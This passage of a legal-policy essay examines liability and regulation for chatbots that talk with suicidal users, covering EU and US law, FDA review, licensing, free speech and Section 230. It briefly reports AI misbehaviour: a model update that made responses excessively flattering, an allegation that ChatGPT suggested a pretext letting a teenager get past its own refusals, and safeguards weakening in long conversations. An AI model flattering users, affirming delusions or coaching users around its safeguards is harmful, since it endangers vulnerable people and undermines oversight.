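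Companies can also argue that nobody designed the chatbot's reply. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in 2025 that when a generative AI system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". Not knowing why would make it hard to trace a reply to a flaw, or to show that a different model would have avoided that reply. But plaintiffs don't have to explain a single reply; they can compare how often two versions fail, much as a drug company can show that one pill causes fewer strokes than another without knowing exactly how either works. The safeguards around the model, such as message checks and alerts to a human, are ordinary software that engineers can test separately.

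If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims fail but the negligence claims do not. The plaintiff would then have to prove that OpenAI owed the user a duty and use the company's internal documents to prove that it was careless.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to pass it into national law.

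The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or a company's servers, and its recitals specifically mention AI systems. A free chatbot counts if a company supplies it as part of its commercial activity. The manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release. Companies also remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates, and can't exclude liability in their terms of service.

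Compensation extends to "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A person whose delusions deepened over months of conversation with a chatbot could therefore claim without any physical injury, though ordinary distress would not be enough.

The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. A family suing over a language model that its own makers can't fully explain would have a good argument for such a presumption, which American plaintiffs do not generally get.

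The objection about words is still open to companies in Europe, however. The directive's recitals state that information is not a product and that the directive does not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A chatbot is software, but its replies are information, so a company could argue that they are excluded. The likely answer is that the defect lies in the software that generated the replies, which is essentially Conway's reasoning. European courts have not yet considered this argument.

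The directive's start date also limits its immediate effect, because the old rules still apply to products already on the market. A substantial modification can make an existing product count as new, so lawyers will argue over whether putting a new model in an existing app does so.

### Bills in Congress

The closest American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and give injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general a federal right to sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. The bill would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Families would still have to prove that the design was defective and that it caused the death, which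 would probably take up most of a trial anyway.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would instead protect developers. It would create a safe harbour when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses AI in serving a client, provided that the developer has published specified information about how the system works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for using the AI competently. The protection would not cover a company whose chatbot talks directly to someone in crisis, so it would not have affected the Raines' case. It could affect a psychologist's patient, who could sue the psychologist for relying on a faulty tool but might have no claim against the company that built it.

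Congress does not appear to have passed either bill.

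## The case for a separate standard written for AI

The AI LEAD Act would classify chatbots as products, while under the functional argument courts would judge them as therapists. Some legislators and scholars think neither category fits. Unlike a therapist, who sees a few dozen patients a week and can phone any of them, a chatbot talks with millions of people and can't phone anyone unless its maker has arranged it. It also differs from a product such as a lawnmower, which works much the same way for every owner, because its replies depend on what the user tells it and can change whenever the company updates the model. On this view, legislators or regulators should decide in advance what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide.

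One advantage of a separate standard is speed. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and no court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product. California has meanwhile passed two laws on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users. A statute also sets requirements for every developer, whereas a verdict concerns one company's past conduct. The drawback is that legislators have to choose precautions before there is much evidence about which ones work.

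### Crisis protocols in California and New York

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, bars a company from running a companion chatbot unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

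From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. That number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users expressed suicidal thoughts. Suppose two companies each report referring 100,000 people, but the first had 110,000 users who expressed suicidal thoughts and the second had 400,000. The second company missed three quarters of them, yet the two reports would look the same. SB 243 requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods, but it limits the report to a short list of items that doesn't include the results.

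The bill once required outside audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, gives injured people no such right, as the law firm Manatt confirms in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go into a suicide prevention fund. A bill introduced in March 2025, the New York Legislature's *Artificial intelligence companion models* (2025), would have let people sue if a violation led them to injure themselves.

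New York enacted *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

The two laws probably differ most in which chatbots they cover. California's definition depends on what a system can do. It includes any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, unless people use it only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit, although a California Legislature analysis contrasts companion chatbots with "general-use models such as ChatGPT". New York's law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions,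 and it excludes those designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. OpenAI would have a much better chance of keeping ChatGPT outside New York's law.

California's second law, SB 1119, leaves less doubt that it covers ChatGPT, because legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It protects only children, and most of it applies from July 2027. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. A company that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify the parent, if the accounts are linked, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The stricter duty to notify a parent wherever practicable applies only after the company learns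 that the child has died or seriously harmed himself.

Other parts of Adam's Law are stricter. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The limits address the problem of safeguards weakening in long conversations, without requiring a family to prove that a safer design was feasible. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and those with revenue of at least $500 million must have an independent audit by 2029. The auditor's report must cover how the company tested whether its precautions work. A child harmed by certain violations can sue for damages, as can a parent on the child's behalf.

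New York followed in October 2026 with a law on minors that takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the law bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a chatbot talks to anyone under 18. The attorney general can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks the rules.

Critics of protocols point out that a company can do much of what one requires by displaying a telephone number. If ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help as often as OpenAI says, it may have repeatedly met the referral requirement of SB 243 before the law existed, yet he kept talking to it about suicide. SB 243 also requires that the protocol aim to prevent harmful content. But the company's duty is to maintain a protocol, and a company whose protocol failed once could still argue that it had maintained one.

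The requirement can still help a family in court. In the invented three-hour conversation, the chatbot showed the man a crisis line only the first time he mentioned suicide. SB 243 requires a referral whenever the user expresses suicidal thoughts, not only the first time. His family could point to the missing referral without hiring an engineer to test the chatbot or a psychologist to say what a therapist would have done. They would still have to prove that the missing referral made a difference.

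Legislators can also require companies to do more than give users the phone number of a crisis line. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI that would require a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly said they were going to kill or harm themselves. The company would also have to notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft was released for public comment, and the final rules may be softer, as China's 2023 rules on generative AI were considerably softer than their draft.

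Having humans take over conversations would be expensive at ChatGPT's scale. If 1.8 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning, and each takeover lasted twenty minutes, the conversations would take 600,000 hours a week, or 20,000 people at thirty hours each. A company with more than a billion users could conceivably employ them, but many would be talking to someone the software had flagged by mistake. Some people also confide in a chatbot because no human is reading, and might stop if they knew a stranger could join the conversation.

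### Utah's filed safety policy

Utah gives companies a legal benefit for adopting a good protocol. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025) covers chatbots whose conversations resemble those with a therapist, if the company claims they can help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe they can. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI. They may not sell what users tell the chatbot or use that information to choose advertisements, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

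The law also creates an affirmative defence, which is a defence that the defendant has to prove. To earn it, a company must file a written safety policy with the state, pay a fee, keep records about the chatbot's underlying models and training data, and have complied with its own policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must explain the chatbot's purpose and limitations, and describe how the company:

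- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot, and follows clinical best practice
- tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist
- identifies foreseeable harms, works to prevent them and lets users report them
- assesses the risk of harm to users and others, and responds in real time when someone is in acute physical danger
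- reviews safety, accuracy and effectiveness regularly and objectively
- tells users that they are talking to AI, what it can do and how to use it safely
- puts users' safety ahead of profit and engagement, prevents discrimination and protects privacy.

The testing requirement brings back the comparison with a therapist, even though the legislature was writing a standard for software. Taken literally, it is also very demanding, because nobody has a reliable figure for how often ordinary therapy harms people. A company would have to estimate that rate before it could show that its chatbot poses no greater risk.

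In practice the defence may be easier to earn. The statute provides for filing a policy but not for state approval of it, so a company can file a mediocre one. A vague policy may even be safer for the company, because the defence depends on having followed it. A promise that a clinician will read every flagged conversation within ten minutes is much easier to break than a promise of "periodic clinical review". Supporters can answer that the company has the burden of proof, and a judge could find that such a vague policy does not describe the procedures the statute requires.

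The defence is also narrower than its length suggests. As codified in the Utah Legislature's *Mental health chatbots*, it applies only to actions under two subsections of Utah's licensing law, which cover unprofessional conduct and unlawful conduct, including unlicensed practice. A company that Illinois could fine for offering therapy without a licensed professional can therefore operate in Utah with some protection from the licensing authorities. The defence would not protect that company if a user or their family sued for negligence or defective design.

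### Review by the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA can keep a medical device off the market until its maker has shown that it is reasonably safe and effective. Medical devices are products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and they can include software. Whether a chatbot counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

Companies can avoid FDA review by marketing their chatbots as wellness products. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under its "general wellness" policy, updated in January 2026, the FDA also does not enforce device rules against low-risk products of this kind. A company needs the agency's permission to market a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but probably not to market the same chatbot as a way to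 manage stress.

The therapy chatbot Woebot closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, attributed this largely to the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. Its former users could still confide in ChatGPT, which the FDA had not reviewed as a treatment.

In November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health. Much of the discussion concerned a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes for an adult with depression, and what would change if people could buy it without a prescription or if it made the diagnosis itself. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the experts called for treating prescribed products with clinical oversight separately from products sold directly to the public. They also wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.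 Tightening that line would do more for most users than stricter review of products that already count as devices, because most chatbots that people confide in have never been reviewed.

The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice, and it has not issued guidance on therapy chatbots since. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker published by the app maker Veisund, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list at the end of September, none of which used generative AI to treat a mental health condition. In July the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app is not a conversational AI.

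California has tied its own rules to FDA review. Under Adam's Law, a companion chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. No generative AI product has FDA authorisation for this, so none currently qualifies for the exception. If that continues, the law will in effect reserve children's mental health treatment for humans. California's governor declined to impose that restriction for people of all ages when he vetoed SB 903.

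The FDA's most substantial publication since the meeting is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026. It covers medical devices in general and proposes no policy. The law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026) explains that the agency is considering requiring more evidence for devices that act more independently and whose output matters more to a patient's health. A chatbot treating suicidal patients on its own would rank high on both counts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea but stresses that the framework should not reach software outside the legal definition of a device, which would leave the wellness route open.

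Products that are devices may also have a quicker route to market. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a summary of a news report, describes a federal programme that lets makers of medical AI offer it to patients before proving it is safe. A therapy chatbot that entered the market this way would treat people while its maker gathered the evidence that review normally requires beforehand.

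Even a thorough FDA review covers only one version of a product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A therapy chatbot built on that model could have started agreeing with patients' delusions even though its maker had changed none of its own code. Since 2022 the FDA has had the power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, but a company cannot plan for changes that another company makes.

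The FDA has begun to consider this problem. Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model, the general model on which a company builds its product. The developer of that model could also give the FDA a file about it, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The company selling the device would still have to prove that its own product was safe. It could avoid unexpected changes by staying on one version of the model, but it would miss later improvements, including better responses to people in crisis.

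### Licensing the AI itself

The FDA's discussion paper also includes an idea close to licensing. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering a "competency-based approach", partly inspired by how human clinicians earn their credentials. A maker would first test the device on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical use.

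Some scholars would go further and treat the software as a kind of practitioner. David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, and Bakul Patel, who once led digital health at the FDA, argued in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that regulators should borrow from the way they oversee doctors. Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and colleagues made a similar case in a 2025 *JAMA Internal Medicine* article on whether it was time to license AI.

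A licence for a therapy chatbot might begin with an exam in which clinicians grade transcripts of its conversations with simulated patients. Supervised practice would follow, with clinicians reading real conversations and stepping in when necessary. Utah has tried something similar for prescriptions. In January 2026 it allowed Doctronic to renew some routine prescriptions by AI, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each drug class before the system could act alone. The chatbot's licence would come up for renewal every year or two, and a board could limit or revoke it after serious failures.

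A chatbot is in some ways easier to examine than a person. A licensing board could put a chatbot through ten thousand simulated crises in a day, which it can't do with a trainee psychologist. The 3,000 supervised hours that many states require of a clinical social worker would take a chatbot an afternoon, because it can talk to thousands of people at once. But if a clinician could read the transcript of an hour's conversation in ten minutes, checking all 3,000 hours would take 500 hours.

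Yet a 3,000-hour supervised trial would probably miss a rare failure. If a chatbot responded disastrously once in every 100,000 conversations, its supervisors would almost certainly see no such response during the trial. At ten million conversations a week, it would happen about 100 times a week. A board would therefore have to rely mainly on monitoring the chatbot after licensing it, whereas the examination matters more for human therapists.

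Updates are a bigger problem for a licence than for FDA review, because licensing depends on the holder remaining more or less the same person. A board could require a new examination after each substantial update. That would be manageable for yearly releases but impractical for weekly adjustments, so the board would need a rule for which updates count as substantial. It could automate much of the retesting, though a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

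Revocation could be too drastic. A board that suspends a psychologist disrupts the care of a few dozen people, who can usually find someone else. Suspending a popular chatbot would cut off everyone who relied on it at once, including some people in crisis. The board could instead order the company to restore an earlier version, or bar the chatbot from treating certain conditions. It would also need some power over the company.

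It is not clear who would issue the licences. States license professionals, while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and the agency's paper deliberately left open whether the FDA would need new powers. If the states issued the licences, a company might have to apply to fifty boards, though the states could agree to recognise one another's decisions, as many already do for psychologists who treat patients by video.

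A licence would also remove the oddity that troubled the dissenting judge in *Brown v. Shyne*. A licensed chatbot would practise lawfully within a defined scope, and a court could hold its maker to the standard of that licence without treating the chatbot as a psychologist.

### Whether obeying the rules should satisfy a court

American courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent, and so can a company that obeys a chatbot law if a reasonable company would have done more. SB 243 and Adam's Law both expressly add to a company's duties under other laws. A company facing a case like the Raines' could show the jury its published protocol, but the protocol alone would not be enough to get the case dismissed.

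Breaking the rules can hurt a company more than following them helps it. Negligence per se suits specific precautions such as crisis referrals, so a family could base a claim on a missing referral far more easily than on a missing licence. This could be especially important in New York, where families cannot sue under the companion law but might still cite a breach of it in an ordinary negligence case.

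Compliance carries more weight in some states. Colorado and Tennessee presume that a product that met applicable government safety standards is not defective, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. FDA review can matter even more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that went through premarket approval, the agency's most demanding form of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that the agency cleared mainly because it was similar to an older one. A therapy chatbot would probably take one of the less demanding routes, so its maker could not count on the protection that Medtronic won in 2008.

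There is a good argument for giving compliance with a statutory standard more weight than most states do. A jury hears about the person who died, but not about the people the same design helped or those a stricter design would have cut off by mistake. One jury might decide that a chatbot should have ended the conversation, and another that it should have kept the user talking. A legislature can at least choose which to require, since a company cannot do both.

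But the rules so far are too modest to deserve much deference. A company can comply with SB 243 without its chatbot ever asking a suicidal user about his intentions. Companies also lobby over the rules' content. OpenAI backed Adam's Law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators eased its requirements. Courts that follow the *T.J. Hooper* rule have reason to be careful with a standard that the industry helped negotiate, though a legislature at least has to listen to other people too.

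The two Medtronic cases suggest a reasonable compromise, in which compliance carries more weight the more closely a regulator examined what went wrong. Suppose an independent auditor had tested a chatbot's responses to suicidal users after 200 messages and found them reliable. If a family then claimed that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, the company would deserve a presumption in its favour, which the family could rebut with better tests. A company that had only filed a policy or shown users a telephone number should get no presumption, because no one outside the company would have checked whether its chatbot was safe.

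## The case against any professional duty

Even if audited companies had a presumption in their favour, juries in other cases would still have to decide what a chatbot should have said to a suicidal man. Character.AI and some free-speech advocates think juries should seldom decide that, and OpenAI has made some of the same arguments. A chatbot only produces words, and American law rarely holds anyone liable for how words affect a listener. A pastor who talks with a troubled parishioner generally does not owe him a therapist's duty of care. On this view, an adult who confides in software after reading that it is not a therapist has made a choice that the law should respect.

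### Songs, films and games

The First Amendment restrains the government, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it has also limited damages in civil suits, because courts enforce them. Character Technologies relied on this rule when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. According to Rinkerman, the company argued that the First Amendment bars suits over harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led to a suicide, and that Garcia's demands would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds "a mountain" of precedent on the company's side.

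Courthouse News reported that the company cited suits over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. In 1988 the California Court of Appeal ruled against the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Osbourne's records. The judges held that the First Amendment protected the song because it did not urge listeners to act at once. In 1979 a federal judge in Florida rejected a suit against three television networks by a boy who had killed his neighbour and blamed years of watching violent programmes. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to hold the makers of video games and a film liable for a school shooting in Kentucky.

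These rulings protect other listeners' access to music. A songwriter cannot know which listener is in danger, and a publisher that had to pay damages for the worst reaction to each song would stop releasing sad ones. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that discusses grief with millions of people.

But a record plays the same words to everybody. The court in the Osbourne case distinguished *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) because the singer had no live interaction with particular listeners. In *Weirum*, a Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station for the driver's death. A chatbot is closer to the disc jockey than to the record, since it answers one person at a time and can detect that the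 person has just mentioned suicide.

Live conversation still has some free-speech protection. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In his case, the Minnesota Supreme Court in 2014 struck down the parts of the state's law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. Five years later, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by telephone to resume a suicide attempt he had abandoned. Both were criminal cases about people who acted deliberately, but they suggest that a chatbot company's free-speech defence would be weakest where the chatbot gave practical help, and stronger where it only sympathised with a user's despair.

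### The speech ruling in *Garcia*

Character Technologies relied on its users' right to hear what its software produced, so it did not need to claim that software has rights. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. Judge Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the right of young male customers to buy beer. She also noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights of its own.

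The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011. Conway wanted to know how they were alike, and said the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model). She took speech to be something that expresses an idea. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a social media company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that system's decisions than a person's.

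Garcia's lawyers argued that a language model has no intentions, so its words carry no message that the Constitution protects, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, added in a brief that copyright law does not protect material that no human created. The copyright comparison is weak because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects audiences. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld an American's right to receive political mail from abroad, and it did not consider whether the foreign publishers had constitutional rights.

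Critics attacked the ruling at once. A post on Eric Goldman's blog called Conway's reasoning befuddled. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) said the ruling broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had misused Barrett's opinion and that early rulings on a new technology have an outsized influence. The critics' argument is stronger. Barrett was writing about software that removes posts, whereas a chatbot writes sentences that people understand and answer. Garcia's own case also depended on what the chatbot's sentences expressed, because they had persuaded her son that a character loved him.

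Even so, Conway's ruling decided little. The case settled before she could revisit the question with evidence, and other judges are free to reject her view. Plaintiffs can win even if chatbot output counts as speech, since a therapist's words are speech and her patients can still sue her over them.

### Professional speech

The Supreme Court has refused to give professionals' speech a lower level of protection, which makes it harder to explain why patients can sue over what professionals say. *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) concerned a California law on centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The law required licensed centres to post a notice about the state's free or cheap services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. The Court ruled for the centres by five votes to four.

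The majority recognised that states have more room to regulate what professionals say in two situations. A state can require them to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their services, and it can regulate conduct in a way that affects speech only incidentally, as when it requires surgeons to explain an operation's risks. The majority also named malpractice suits as a traditional way of regulating professional conduct. This tradition is the best reply to the argument from songs and games, because there is no comparable tradition of listeners suing singers for careless lyrics.

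Colorado tried to fit its ban on conversion therapy for minors into the second category by calling talk therapy a treatment. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, eight justices rejected that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for them that the First Amendment "is no word game", and that all the counsellor did was speak. He held that licensing laws have traditionally governed professionals' qualifications rather than their opinions. He also distinguished the ban from malpractice law, which requires a patient to prove that a breach of duty injured her. That requirement leaves speakers some "breathing room", whereas Colorado could have fined a counsellor or taken her licence without showing that she had harmed anyone.

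Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, replied that a standard of care always favours some viewpoints over others. For example, she wrote, a state may forbid doctors to encourage a patient's suicide. She quoted a scholar who said that patients come to a professional for "competence, not debate". The Bloomberg Law opinion piece *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicted a wave of challenges to limits on what professionals may tell their clients.

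### What *Chiles* means for AI therapy laws

Colorado conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it forbade licensed counsellors to give. The new AI laws instead reserve therapeutic talk for licence holders and bar companies from offering it. Gorsuch described licensing laws as rules about qualifications, which gives Illinois a good defence of its ban. The state can argue that it requires a therapist to be a trained person but does not restrict her opinions.

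A company could still use much of his opinion against Illinois. A therapy chatbot only talks, so the state cannot escape the First Amendment by labeling the talk as treatment. The ban also depends on the subject of the conversation, because a company may offer a chatbot that discusses cooking but not one that treats depression. Laws that regulate speech by its subject generally have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing suicide is surely a compelling interest, but a ban on all AI therapy, including exercises for mild anxiety, is hard to call narrow.

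Illinois also can't rely too heavily on tradition. Gorsuch noted that the first state bill to license counsellors seems to date from 1976, which he considered recent. States have licensed psychologists since the 1940s and doctors for far longer, so the outcome may depend on which profession a court uses for comparison.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that restricted a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She suggested that the strictest review might not suit such laws when they apply in doctors' and counsellors' offices. Illinois would probably want a court to treat its act as such a law. Even if Kagan and Sotomayor agreed, and Jackson joined them, the state would need two more votes. The Court has not decided whether a state may reserve therapeutic talk for humans.

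Narrower laws are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment has never fully protected fraud, so Pennsylvania has a strong case against a character that gives a false licence number, provided that a court accepts that users might believe it. Required notices are mostly safe too, although in *NIFLA* the Court found that California had placed an unjustified burden on unlicensed pregnancy centres by making them include a 29-word statement in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. A one-line notice telling users that they are talking to software should survive.

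A rule that forbids a chatbot to encourage suicide but lets it discourage suicide is harder to defend than it sounds, because it favours one viewpoint. Few judges would want to strike it down, but after *Chiles* a state would need to argue more than that the rule regulates health care. It might argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide is assisting it, which the Minnesota court allowed the state to prohibit, or that the rule would survive strict scrutiny.

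An injured user who sues for damages avoids some of these problems because she has to prove breach and injury, which is what Gorsuch thought made malpractice law tolerable. A family that says ChatGPT took on a therapist's work can therefore appeal to a long tradition of suits over professional advice, while a family that sues over a defective product has to separate the chatbot's design from its words. But the tradition helps the first family only if the court agrees that the chatbot was doing professional work, and Character.AI would answer that its users were talking to a fictional character. An order telling a company which conversations to end, like the one the Raines want, is more vulnerable to challenge than damages because it controls speech before anyone has been hurt.

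### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI argued that Adam's death resulted at least partly from his own misuse of ChatGPT. The company's terms barred anyone under 18 from using the chatbot without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said Adam had broken all of these rules. It added that he had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that the people around him had not responded when he sought help.

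Suppose a 45-year-old engineer knows how language models work, reads the warnings, ignores repeated suggestions to call a crisis line, and invents a story to get answers the chatbot has refused to give. It is hard to see what more he could fairly ask of the company. If the law treated him as incapable of choosing whom to talk to, it would also take that choice from many people who have thought about suicide and manage their lives well.

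Adam was 16. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and it judges whether a child was careless by the care expected of children of the same age, intelligence and experience. His parents never agreed to the terms on their own behalf. Their lawyers allege that ChatGPT suggested the pretext that helped him get past its refusals. If so, it would be odd to describe the evasion as his alone.

Misuse is a complete defence in California only when the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to show that here, because it instructed ChatGPT on how to respond to users who talk about suicide. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and blamed the user for 30% of it, the company would owe at most $7 million.

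Some courts refuse to make that reduction against a therapist's patient. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a hospital could not blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself when its staff's job was to prevent it. Under that rule, a professional cannot rely on a defence that works for an ordinary company, which gives OpenAI good reason to resist being compared to a professional. No court has ruled on the merits of *Raine*, so it is undecided whether OpenAI's defence will succeed.

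### Warnings and releases

Disclaimers have already helped OpenAI win one case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. One of her reasons was that the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact.

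The journalist in *Walters* was a calm professional who soon checked the story. A man in a manic episode does not learn from a warning about factual mistakes that a chatbot may agree with his delusions. Still, *Walters* shows that a notice can matter even when it is not a valid release, because it affects what a reasonable person would believe.

OpenAI's terms have told users that they rely on the service at their own risk, but section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. The state's supreme court also held in 2007 that a release, or promise not to sue, generally can't cover gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. A release might still defeat an adult's claim of ordinary negligence, unless a court extended the rule in *Tunkl*, which stops hospitals from enforcing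 such releases against patients, to chatbots.

Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a person who never read a warning, or who already knew of the danger, usually can't win a claim that the warning was inadequate. Character Technologies argued that Garcia had to show that she habitually read warnings and monitored her son's devices. Conway found no authority for requiring this at the start of a case, and accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of the danger. The company could have challenged that allegation at trial.

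### Section 230

OpenAI's answer in *Raine* also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from being held liable as publishers of what their users write. If the defence succeeds, it can end a suit before a jury considers any standard of care. Character Technologies' motion to dismiss *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment and Florida tort law rather than Section 230.

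Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information is a content provider. A forum is therefore protected when a user posts a cruel message, but if ChatGPT writes the same message, OpenAI seems to be the provider because no user wrote it.

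It would be a weak defense for a company to say that the model learned from text other people wrote, or that it produced the message only because the user asked for it. A journalist who learned to write from other people's articles is still responsible for her own. As for the prompt, a federal appeals court held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. That website had only required users to answer questions about such things as their sex and sexual orientation. A chatbot contributes more, because it composes every word of its reply.

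The estate of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University addressed Section 230 before OpenAI could raise it. According to Rinkerman's description of the complaint, the estate argues that OpenAI develops what ChatGPT tells its users and does not passively store what others have written. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover AI-generated text. Justice Gorsuch assumed the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, but his remark has no legal force, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

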